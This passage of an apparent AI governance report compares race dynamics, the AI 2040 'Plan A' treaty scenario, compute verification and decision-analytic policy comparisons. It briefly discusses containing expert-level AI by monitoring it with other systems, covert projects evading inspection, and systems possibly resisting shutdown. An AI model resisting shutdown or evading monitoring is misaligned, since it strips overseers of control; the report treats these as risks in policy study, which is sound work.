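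*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, is less dangerous than racing. It points out that states that fear a rival's decisive advantage have as much reason to cooperate as to race, because either could prevent that advantage. Sabotage threats might therefore be most useful as a temporary measure. Barnett and Scher suggest studying how states could move from such threats to a verified agreement, for instance by promising non-aggression and shared benefits.

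### One pause, with and without rivals

Suppose the leading developer stops training new models for six months because it no longer trusts its safety methods. The pause can achieve very different things in a scenario with rivals than in one with a single actor.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides a useful model for these scenarios, in which two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and the risk grows as that gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

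This example uses invented values to model the pause. One unit is a month of development at full speed, and safety knowledge advances by half a unit a month. The leader starts 3 units beyond the safe level, and each unit beyond that level adds 1 percentage point to the monthly rate of disaster.

| What happens | Distance beyond the safe level after six months | Chance of disaster during the six months |
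|---|---|---|
| The leader doesn't pause | 6 | 24% |
| The leader pauses and has no rivals | 0 | 9% |
| The leader pauses; a rival nine months behind races | 0 | 9% |
| The leader pauses; a rival three months behind races | 3 | 13% |
| The leader pauses; a rival one month behind races | 5 | 19% |
| The leader pauses; a rival three months behind races, then stops when it draws level | 0 | 9% |

In the one-actor scenario, the pause cuts the risk by almost two-thirds and lets safety knowledge catch up completely, so an analyst would recommend pausing for as long as safety research needs. If a rival three months behind keeps racing, the pause still helps at first, because the most advanced AI in the world doesn't improve until the rival catches up. But by the sixth month, the world is as far beyond the safe level as when the pause began, and the company that paused has lost its lead.

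The last row has two competing firms but gives the same result as the one-actor scenario, because the rival races only until it catches up and then stops as well. Fudenberg and Koh show that self-interested firms can behave this way without a treaty or a regulator. A firm that has caught up knows that going further would expose it to the same disaster and might prompt its competitor to resume racing.

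Whether firms pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. For two equally advanced firms at the edge of the safe level, pacing pays more than racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

λ is the effective yearly rate of disaster from racing, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. The difference α − β is how fast each firm's profits grow when both race. If racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, pacing is more profitable when the rate of disaster is at least 5 percent a year.

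Passing this threshold doesn't guarantee restraint. Firms race when the danger is low. When it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, but pacing still is. Over a range in between, both are stable, so each firm does what it expects the others to do. Public commitments and outside evaluators could matter most in that range, because they can change what firms expect.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before the rival responds, so cheating is more tempting. This seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, who found that information raises the danger. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival cheat and respond, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. A scenario writer therefore has to decide whether the actors can still react to what they learn, as they clearly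 could in 2026.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that neither firm can win permanently and that both know how dangerous racing is. It is plausible that real rivals would expect a permanent lead or underestimate the danger, which would make them harder to restrain.

The leader's actions during its pause can matter as much as the rival's response. Fudenberg and Koh hold the speed of safety progress fixed, but a company that stopped training might move hundreds of researchers to safety work and publish their findings. If this doubled safety progress to one unit a month, the safe level would reach the frontier after three months, just as the rival caught up with the leader, and would then rise at the same rate as the frontier. The chance of disaster over the six months would be about 4 percent, even though the rival never slowed down. If safety researchers instead need increasingly capable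 models for their experiments, a pause could slow them, and the table's figures would be too optimistic.

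## A worked case: the AI 2040 scenario and its alternatives

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause or race, but they can't sign a treaty. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 on a treaty to slow AI development, one year before AI would have completely taken over AI research. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, and the AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the treaty. The scenario depends on governments acting before a dangerous capability exists and on rivals accepting the same limits.

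### A recommendation that contains predictions

AI 2040 presents Plan A, which its authors describe as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They think governments should adopt the plan but don't expect them to. They do predict what would happen if governments adopted it. For example, the scenario's economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032 and 2033, which is roughly what they would expect under the plan. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy throughout and recommended nothing.

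These predictions can be tested only if governments adopt the plan. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from late July 2026, the authors gave a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it would happen. If it did, Kokotajlo still saw roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply about a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. The authors recommend the plan because they think the alternatives are worse.

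China's agreement falls between recommendation and prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors have the American government make only good choices, while every other country acts in its own interests and tries to thwart America when that pays off. They think China would plausibly accept the American offer, but they assume that Washington makes it. An American president can decide whether to make the offer, while a British minister has to plan without knowing whether America will make it or how China will respond.

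Readers have had trouble telling the plan's aspirations from its forecasts. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before publication, made this complaint, and that co-author Thomas Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two.

### Scenario scrutiny

AI 2040 is written as a story because, it argues, most AI policy proposals fail a test it calls "scenario scrutiny". The test is to try to write a detailed and plausible account of how a policy would succeed. If this proves difficult, the policy is probably less likely to work than it seemed, or has side effects that its supporters haven't admitted.

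One proposal is that the United States should pause AI development once it becomes dangerous. A writer who turns this into a story has to decide who declares the danger, what test they use, what happens to models that hospitals already rely on, and what the Chinese government does in the third month. The AI Futures Project thinks few people write such stories because they expose awkward problems in the writer's own policies, and writing one about a rival's policy is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain.

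Detail also lets critics raise specific objections that they could not raise against a vague proposal for "reciprocal security assurances". In the scenario, China builds data centres in Canada as part of a system of mutual guarantees. Kyle Corbitt objected, in a comment that Zvi quotes, that Canadian voters would never accept thousands of Chinese data centres just because their country was an easy target for the United States.

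Like a role-playing game, though, a written scenario is more useful for finding faults in a plan than for estimating its chance of success. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, says that the scenario probably makes the future look more familiar and understandable than it will be.

### From the deal to superintelligence

The dates below come from the scenario, Kokotajlo's and Alexander's accounts of it, and a summary on the Japanese technology site ITmedia, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

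| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI improves but can't yet automate coding fully. It becomes the leading issue in the 2028 American election. |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and pause the development of new models. Existing models stay in use. |
| 2030 | Most countries have joined a consortium. Without the deal, companies would have fully automated AI research this year. |
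| 2030–2035 | The consortium lets capability rise gradually, up to the level of top human experts. |
| 2035–2039 | Capability stays at that level while researchers work on alignment. AI does about 85 percent of all work by 2035, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. |
| 2040 | Governments judge AI safe enough to relax the limits, and superintelligence follows. |

After the first pause, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling AI, but only below a ceiling on capability. The American and Chinese governments raise the ceiling by the same amount at the same time. They stop raising it at what AI 2040 calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which is as good as a leading human expert in essentially every profession.

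The consortium pauses at expert-level AI because it relies on containment. AI systems run in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. The consortium therefore has vast numbers of expert-level systems work on alignment before anyone builds something more capable. If that work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely, so 2040 isn't a deadline.

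### What each policy is meant to solve

Research transparency is mainly a way to verify compliance. Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but data centres that serve customers stay private. Publication also lets outside scientists find dangerous practices, which could help governments agree about the danger.

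Governments can't rely on publication unless they know where the chips are. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can inspect. AI 2040 estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, without a world regulator.

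Spreading capability to dozens of companies in several countries is meant to make holding back worthwhile. A developer has less to fear from slowing down if no rival can build a decisive lead, and China, which is behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would give up its lead, but the authors think it would also escape a race that could end in disaster or dictatorship. They cap economic growth at one doubling a year for a similar reason. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. If they started equal, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years.

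The spread adds risk because each new company at the frontier could cheat. In most versions of the race that Armstrong and his colleagues modelled, adding teams increased the danger. Plan A would avoid this only if inspectors could watch dozens of developers as closely as they now need to watch a few.

Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to enforce a deal and make it last. It resembles the sabotage threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but with the targets arranged in advance. Chips accumulate while a deal holds, a stock Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder", so a race that resumed later would go faster than the one the deal interrupted. *AI 2040* proposes that each side be able to destroy the computing capacity the other has built since the deal began, either through kill switches the rival controls or by placing new data centres in third countries. American data centres might go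 to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada, where the other power could destroy them without bloodshed.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity when the deal begins and 1,000 when it collapses, the tenfold growth Kokotajlo mentions as possible. If both sides destroy what they built under the deal, they resume the race with 100 units. But nobody can destroy published algorithms. If algorithms had become 50% more efficient each year for five years, those 100 units would do the work that about 760 did at the start. The plan therefore reverses much less of the progress than you would expect from counting chips alone.

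Carrying out the threat would also harm the country that made it. By 2035 most of the economy depends on AI, so a government that destroyed its rival's new data centres would risk losing its own in retaliation, and much of its country would stop functioning. That is a strong reason not to break the deal openly, but it makes the threat hard to believe as a punishment for a small violation. A threat to shut down one or two data centres at a time would be more credible.

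### Barely early, and built for cheating

By the definitions used here, the deal narrowly counts as early governance, since its limits take effect in 2029 and AI would otherwise have fully automated its own research in 2030. Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so if work began only when the deal was signed, inspectors might not have it until 2031. The pause on new models is supposed to cover this gap. A complete stop is easier to police than a ceiling, but inspectors would still need to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or secretly training a new model.

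The response in AI 2040 is coordinated, because the leading powers and most other countries follow one set of limits. It most closely resembles a US–China deal that others join. The deal doesn't depend on trust, since AI 2040 assumes that China hides as many chips as it can and uses them to train dangerous AI, and that the United States might do the same. AI 2040 also expects the agreement to weaken eventually, so it aims to finish the most important work within about a decade.

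RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* supports some of this design. In its game-theoretic model, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The paper finds that rivals can't credibly promise restraint without domestic oversight, even when both want it, because a government that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying. It also finds that verification deters less as AGI comes to seem imminent, because little time remains to punish cheating. A deal signed a year before the critical capability would face this problem.

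### Plans B, C, D and S

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four other courses of action, which it considers the main ways the United States could respond. The table below presents them as Kokotajlo described them to 80,000 Hours, and its last column applies this report's definitions.

| Plan | What the United States does | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| A: coordinated slowdown | Makes a verified deal with China and raises capability slowly | Coordinated |
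| B: fight China | Adds modest safeguards and tries to hold back Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage | Competitive |
| C: burn the lead | Adds safeguards that cost no more than a few months, so that it stays ahead of China | Competitive |
| D: default | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can and brings AI into the armed forces | Competitive |
| S: shut it all down | Agrees with other countries to stop creating new AI, though existing models may stay in use | Coordinated |

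A government could adopt Plan C's safeguards early and still fail to control the danger, because its lead would limit how much the safeguards could slow development. Under Plan B, the government would try to enlarge that lead by force, which might allow more time for safety work but would carry a higher risk of war.

In AI 2040's short stories about Plans B, C and D, the American government first tries to negotiate, but the talks fail because it won't let China verify American compliance. An American president who wanted Plan A would therefore have to persuade Congress and the companies to accept Chinese inspection of American data centres, which may be harder than persuading them to slow down. The RAND researchers reached a similar conclusion from their model, in which the rival that loses more from transparency determines whether mutual restraint is feasible.

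The list omits one obvious response, a government takeover of the AI companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the American government might do this, which would appeal to voters who dislike the companies and to officials who see AI as a weapon. A takeover wouldn't rule out a deal, since two governments can inspect each other's national projects. But it would work against the spread of capability to many companies, which AI 2040 relies on to prevent a concentration of power.

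### Plan A or Plan S: how long would a deal last?

Supporters of Plan A and Plan S both think that the current race is dangerous and that governments should agree to stop it. They disagree about whether to let AI improve while the agreement holds, and much of that dispute depends on how long the agreement would last.

Lifland estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that a deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, with each outcome accounting for about half of the risk. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of either outcome within ten years would be about 58 to 64 percent, and the chance of dissolution about one in three. By this estimate, the deal in AI 2040 would probably not survive in good condition until 2040, although the risk might fall once inspections were routine.

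Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because it would achieve more even if a deal later collapsed. After three years of Plan A, researchers would have had three years of help from better AI systems on alignment, while three years of Plan S would have gained the world time but much less useful work.

Much depends on how long each plan can last. For illustration, suppose Plan A needs ten years and a cautious version of Plan S needs twenty.

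| Annual risk that the deal declines | Chance that it lasts ten years | Chance that it lasts twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 39% | 15% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% |

If the longer plan had a 9 percent chance of failing each year, which roughly matches Lifland's estimate, it would probably fail before it finished. At 2 percent, ten more years of caution might be worth the added risk. The history of arms control offers evidence for both rates. Alexander notes that the American–Russian START treaties lasted for decades, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

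Supporters of a halt also question how much better AI would help with alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Zvi quotes, thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He expects the honest answer to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he doubts people would listen. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

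Another advantage of a halt is that its rule is simple. Inspectors have to find out whether anyone is training a new frontier model. Under Plan A, officials in many countries must repeatedly judge whether a more capable system is safe enough. Companies press them to say yes, even though one wrong judgement could be fatal.

Participants in the online discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* disagreed about which plan has better political prospects. One argued that recent momentum favoured Plan S. Another replied that no deal to stop all AI progress could last for millennia, and that when it ended the world would face the same choice again, perhaps with a stronger China.

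Plan A and Plan S initially differ less than this debate suggests, because both begin with a deal, a count of the world's chips and a pause. Plan A's pause lasts about a year. In the version of Plan S that Lifland finds most attractive, the pause would last at least three to five years, and AI development would then resume very slowly. A government could begin the pause before choosing between the plans, but it would have to choose sooner if it promised the companies a date for resuming.

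### Too many unlikely steps

Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, first thought Plan A needed too many improbable things to go right. He later decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem, and called Plan A a good plan. Zvi, who doesn't endorse the plan as written, answers that every real future contains unlikely events, but that a good plan shouldn't depend on too many specific ones.

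That answer is incomplete because a planner still needs to know which steps are indispensable. Co-author Ryan Greenblatt gives a better answer. He thinks the plan would still do considerable good if governments carried it out partially or badly, and that verification and strong transparency alone would achieve much of the benefit. If he is right, those two steps deserve priority over compute destruction and the citizens' dividend that replaces lost wages.

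The political steps have drawn the most scepticism. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Kokotajlo replies that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander adds that governments adopt large changes in a crisis and tend to choose from existing plans.

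Recent events favour those sceptical of a deal. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* argued after September's summit that incident reporting was the most feasible form of cooperation, since each government fears that slowing down would help the other. But AI 2040 places its deal in 2029, under a president elected largely on AI policy. Reluctance in 2026 is strong evidence against an early deal and weaker evidence against a later one, though a later deal may come too late.

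### Progress outside the large data centres

Monitoring large data centres works less well if researchers find algorithms that need few chips. AI 2040 estimates that a covert project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, but this depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If the project starts with 1.5 percent of the computing power that the racing companies had in 2029, its algorithms would have to become about 67 times more efficient to match what those companies could do then.

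If algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the project would get there in about four years. If efficiency improved by only 50% each year, it would take a little over ten. On this rough reckoning, an estimate of a decade requires algorithmic progress to slow dramatically under the deal. In the scenario, the consortium tries to slow it by getting most new capability from larger training runs, and companies have less reason to seek better algorithms because they can't keep them secret. But publishing all research also gives the covert project every improvement.

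A defender of the plan replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less computing than frontier systems use have been rare. That is a fair answer about a single discovery, but it doesn't address the steady improvement in the calculation above. This improvement becomes more dangerous after 2035, when the public projects stop at the ceiling and a hidden project could catch up and pass them.

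### Concentrated power

Critics worry that controls over the world's computing power would lead to authoritarian government. AI 2040 argues that the race is the greater danger, and predicts that it would leave one to three companies, or a few officials, in command of all the most capable AI. Under Plan A anyone could see which values developers were training into their systems, and users could choose among many similar products.

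This is a good answer about companies but less convincing about states. Washington and Beijing would jointly control the chip supply and set the ceiling, and Alexander describes the other countries as observers who "sort-of-but-not-really" vote. Those countries would get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. If the two governments later agreed to reduce that share, it isn't clear who could stop them.

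The ending concentrates power in another way. Around 2040, once people are confident that AI systems are aligned, governments give those systems final control over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making everyday policy. One participant in the discussion of Plan A legislation called it abhorrent to hand over control in barely over a decade. Ngo and Zvi would also prefer a slower handover, and Zvi reports that the authors would too. Alexander says that if the AI systems concluded after the handover that superintelligence could not be built safely until 2100, people should wait. But a mistaken handover might be impossible to reverse, and people would then be relying on the judgement of systems they had been wrong to trust to decide how long to wait.

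### What the delay would cost

Some object that people would die because delay postponed cures, but Alexander replies that Plan A would be slow only compared with an uncontrolled explosion in AI capability. He imagines the plan bringing a cure for cancer by 2035 and faster growth than most enthusiasts expect without it. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, existing models would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

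These replies rely on the group's economic predictions, which Zvi considers too optimistic, though he thinks the plan could survive slower growth. People who expect much slower progress in AI have little reason to accept the replies. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, for example, found the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Zvi says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan, and Alexander concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI will bring only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

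Being wrong in that way may do less harm than either suggests. If AI never reached top-expert level, a ceiling there would restrict nobody. Companies would still lose about a year of development in the first pause, along with their trade secrets, and governments would have to pay for inspections. Losing trade secrets could do the most harm, because investors would have less reason to fund research that competitors could copy at once.

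### If the deal came in 2027, in 2031 or without China

The comparisons below are this report's own analysis, not the AI Futures Project's. They use two dates for roughly the same capability. The first is 2030, when the scenario assumes AI research would become fully automated without a deal. The second is 2027, when the group's newer forecast places a superhuman AI researcher. The last column assumes that world AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, the rate in an Epoch AI estimate that 80,000 Hours cites.

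| Year of the deal | If the capability would arrive in 2030 | If it would arrive in 2027 | Computing capacity when the deal begins (2029 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Three years early | Barely early, or already late | About 9 |
| 2029 | One year early | Two years late | 100 |
| 2031 | One year late | Four years late | About 1,100 |

A deal in 2027 would leave time to develop monitoring technology before it was urgently needed. It would also leave far fewer chips in place if the agreement later collapsed, since each side would destroy only what it had built after signing. And it would give sanctions longer to work. Suppose cheating is worth 10 units, the other side detects it after six months, and sanctions then take away 1 unit a month until the cheater reaches the capability it is seeking. If that capability is three years away, the cheater would lose 30 units, which is enough to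 deter cheating, but if it is one year away, the loss would be only 6 units, which is too little.

Political support would be weaker in 2027, because in the scenario AI becomes the leading election issue only in 2028. But if the AI Futures Project's newer forecast, from November, is right, governments that wait for that election will miss the deadline that the 2029 deal was meant to meet. The deal, which was the project's example of barely early governance, would then be an example of late governance.

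On the scenario's original timeline, superintelligence would already exist by 2031. A ceiling on new training would no longer be enough, so governments would have to shut down or restrict systems already running, perhaps against the resistance of those systems or whoever controlled them. The leading power would also have less reason to accept a tie. If the step from automated research to superintelligence took several years instead of months, a 2031 deal could still prevent the worst outcome.

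Without China, Plan A becomes close to Plan C. Kokotajlo now favours starting this way, with the United States adopting rules first and inviting China to match them. One measure he supports would require companies to use, for example, 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and development. He argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. If half of China's progress depends on American work, and China is six months behind, Chinese developers would need about twelve months to catch up during an American pause, instead of six.

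American rules would also give the government the domestic oversight that the RAND researchers consider necessary for a credible promise to China. But if the United States alone adopted Plan A's research transparency, it would help Chinese developers catch up faster. It would probably have to share frontier research only with inspectors until China accepted the same limits.

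## Comparing policies across the scenarios and checking them against events

A government considering Plan A doesn't know whether the dangerous capability will arrive in 2027 or 2035, or whether China would accept the same limits. It can still compare its options by estimating how badly each would turn out in each future. The comparison depends heavily on those estimates, so the government should decide in advance which events would make it revise them.

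### Expected loss, worst case and regret

Suppose the danger comes either soon or late, and rivals either join the government's rules or refuse. The government can bind developers early, wait, or build capacity by training inspectors now and passing a law whose limits start when an AI system passes a named test (the trigger). The losses below are invented and combine harm from AI with the cost of the rules.

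| Policy | Soon, rivals join | Soon, rivals refuse | Late, rivals join | Late, rivals refuse | Mean | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind early | 20 | 60 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 60 | 5 |
| Build capacity, bind at the trigger | 30 | 55 | 10 | 20 | 28.75 | 55 | 10 |
| Wait | 70 | 75 | 12 | 22 | 44.75 | 75 | 50 |

A policy's expected loss is its average loss across the futures, weighted by how likely each one is. If all four futures are equally likely, this is the simple mean, and building capacity has a slightly lower expected loss than binding early. Building capacity also has the smallest worst-case loss of the policies compared.

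A policy's regret is its loss in a given future minus the loss under the best policy for that future. If the danger comes soon and rivals join, binding early is best, with a loss of 20, while building capacity has a regret of 10 and waiting has a regret of 50. Across the four futures, the regrets are 0, 5, 5 and 5 for binding early; 10, 0, 0 and 0 for building capacity; and 50, 20, 2 and 2 for waiting. A government that wants to keep its largest regret small should therefore bind early, which limits that regret to 5.

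Waiting ranks last on all three measures. With these losses, it is worse than building capacity in every future, so it is never the better choice of the two, whatever the probabilities. But if the danger comes late, waiting loses 3 units less than binding early.

Expected loss suits a government that trusts its probabilities, and the worst case suits one that fears an outcome it couldn't recover from. But the worst-case measure counts only each policy's largest loss, so a policy that lost 54 units in every future would rank first, although its mean loss would be almost twice that of either leading policy. Regret can be calculated without probabilities, and a minister may care about it because a later inquiry would ask what else she could have done. But it leaves out harm that none of the policies could prevent. If every policy led to extinction in one future, they would all have zero regret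 there, so that future wouldn't affect the choice, though it should make the planner look for another policy.

The choice between binding early and building capacity turns on one probability. Let a be the chance that the danger comes soon and rivals join. Binding early saves 10 units in that future and costs 5 more in each of the others, so it has the lower expected loss when

10a > 5(1 − a),

which means when a is above one third. The planner can choose between these two policies without estimating the other three probabilities separately.

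### Changing one number

The loss of 30 for building capacity, when the danger comes soon and rivals join, depends on the trigger working on time. If a company kept its most capable system secret for a year, and the late start of the limits raised the loss to 45, the policy's mean loss would rise to 32.5 and its largest regret to 25. Binding early would then do better on both measures, though building capacity would still have the better worst case.

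Building capacity does better on both mean and regret if this loss is below 25, and binding early does better on both if it is above 35. Between those values, each policy is better on one measure. Few planners could estimate such a loss to within 10 units, so the most they should conclude from the table is that waiting is a mistake and the other two policies are close.

A stranger weakness of regret is that adding a policy nobody should choose can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose an official suggests a voluntary code, with losses of 40, 70, 2 and 30. It is worse than both leading policies on every measure, but it does very well if the danger comes late and rivals join. Binding early now has a regret of 13 in that future, while the largest regret of building capacity stays at 10, so the government would switch to building capacity. A planner who uses regret should therefore settle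 the list of serious options before calculating it.

Robust decision making repeats a comparison of policies under thousands of different assumptions, so the result depends less on any one number. Most published comparisons of AI policies are much simpler, and their scores come directly from people's judgement.

### Whose judgement supplies the scores

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), written for Convergence Analysis, compares three broad strategies. Under cooperative development, regulation at home and abroad gives trustworthy developers a lead, which they use to build and spread defensive AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a small group of allies takes close control of its AI companies and races to get ahead of everyone else. Under a global moratorium, countries jointly slow or halt development above some level of capability.

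They rated the strategies against how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current techniques are enough. At levels 8 to 10, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The results are roughly as follows.

| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
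| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

When the timeline is extremely short, they lean towards a moratorium even if alignment is fairly easy, because misuse and war would still be serious dangers.

SammyDMartin and colleagues drew the three strategies from the literature and from discussions with experts, but the ratings are their own. They also assumed that a planner starts out indifferent between the strategies and that all three are feasible in principle. These assumptions favor the moratorium most, since the researchers consider it the hardest of the three to get governments to adopt. If transformative AI arrives within five years, the left-hand column applies, and the strategy recommended there may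 well be the hardest to achieve.

The grid has no axis for whether rivals cooperate. That is instead built into two of the strategies, so the comparison is partly between a moratorium that countries have agreed to and a race they haven't avoided. A government can attempt a moratorium but can't guarantee one. SammyDMartin and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt may be much worse than none, because it could slow only the most careful developers. A loss table would give an attempted moratorium a very bad score in the futures where rivals refuse.

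A reader of the paper objected that governments don't know which cell of the grid they are in. The reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because misaligned AI would do so much more harm than delay. A co-author agreed that a calculation with probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more heavily than the grid does. The grid shows the best strategy for someone who is certain about both axes, which can differ from the best strategy under uncertainty.

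Their case for cooperative development also rests on how easily a government could switch strategies later, which a table of losses leaves out. A government could move from cooperative development to either of the other strategies, but leaving a race is much harder because racing destroys the trust that an agreement needs. This is also a reason to build capacity first if the scores are close.

In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) tested policies for Europe against its five scenarios, starting with more than forty options. Seven staff members independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and assessed how it would perform in each scenario. They also rated their confidence in each option and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options and published a verdict in words for each scenario. Here are four of them.

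| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential |
| Fund basic AI safety research | Valuable | Important | Critical | Highly valuable | Essential |
| Build technology to verify agreements | Less immediately needed | Moderate | Essential | Essential | Important |
| Harmonise AI deployment rules across the EU | Most valuable | Most valuable | Moderate | Helpful | Useful |

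Hiring experts does well in all five scenarios, and it is hard to imagine a future in which a government would benefit from understanding less about AI. But the verdicts are too imprecise to rank the options. It is unclear whether "vital" is better than "essential", and the verdicts describe benefits without subtracting costs. The report is also inconsistent about which measures are urgent. Six options have the top rating for urgency, including hiring experts and making models harder to misuse. The conclusion leaves those two out of its discussion of what can't wait and includes semiconductor policy and simpler digital regulation instead.

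CFG describes the twenty options as parts of one system, so adopting only some of them may not bring a proportional share of the benefits. Yet the evaluators scored each option separately, and CFG acknowledges that this method doesn't capture how one option affects the value of another. A government that can adopt only five of them would have to work out those effects itself.

CFG's selection rule also excludes a kind of policy that planners should want, because it looks for options that help in several scenarios and sets aside important ones that are useful mainly in one. For example, a legal power to stop a training run within an hour might be worthless if progress stalls but decisive if AI starts to automate its own research. A government that lacked this power in the second case would regret that more than almost anything else. Before discarding such policies, planners should compare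 them by the largest regret that going without them could cause.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, drew on a much larger group for the judgements in its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. It first put 22 questions to 55 leading figures in the field, then asked 335 futurists, diplomats and AI experts from 65 countries to assess 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. It uses Real-Time Delphi, a survey method that lets participants revise their answers over several weeks as they see other people's arguments. The ratings appear in its *State of the Future 20.0*.

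In the study's third phase, Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn each wrote a scenario that runs to 2035. The scenarios range from failure to success. As a result of the study, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on artificial general intelligence.

The Millennium Project consulted nearly fifty times as many people as CFG, but its survey came before the scenarios, so the ratings describe how good each governance model seems in general rather than in each scenario. A model that needs every major power to join might get a high average rating and still fail completely in a future where China stays out. The project could learn about such cases by asking respondents to rate all five models in all five scenarios, which would take 25 answers from each person.

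All three comparisons rely on people who follow AI closely and could make the same mistakes. Adding more of them reduces random error but not shared errors, such as the belief that a frightening incident will make governments cooperate. A planner can look for shared errors by inviting a few people who expect the scenarios to be wrong and publishing individual scores as well as averages.

### Signposts

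A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that helps a planner tell which scenario the world is moving towards. It needs a deadline, because without one a planner can always say that the event may still happen. It should also be much more likely in one scenario than in the others.

In the loss table, building capacity has a lower expected loss than binding early when the chance that the danger comes soon and rivals join is below one third. Suppose a planner puts that chance at 25 percent and so builds capacity. Washington and Beijing then agree to admit each other's inspectors. If that agreement had an 80 percent chance of happening in this future and a 20 percent chance otherwise, the planner should raise the estimate to 57 percent and bind early. If they had instead issued a friendly joint statement, with a 90 percent chance in this future and 70 percent otherwise, the estimate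 would rise only to 30 percent, and the planner should keep building capacity.

The following list would help distinguish early from late governance and coordinated from competitive responses. The EU date is set in law, and the others are illustrative.

| Date | What to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2027 | The United States and China publish the same definition of a reportable AI incident, with a deadline for reporting one | A coordinated response is becoming more likely; if they don't, a competitive one is |
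| June 30, 2027 | At least two rival companies accept the same limit on training, and outside evaluators confirm that they are keeping it | The same, among companies |
| December 2, 2027 | The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems begin without another delay | Early rules can take effect on schedule, at least for particular uses |
| December 31, 2027 | The United States or China has a binding limit on fully automated AI research in force | Early governance in that country, if the capability doesn't exist yet |
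| Any date | Outside evaluators report that AI can run a whole research laboratory unaided | Limits on this capability that aren't yet in force will be late |

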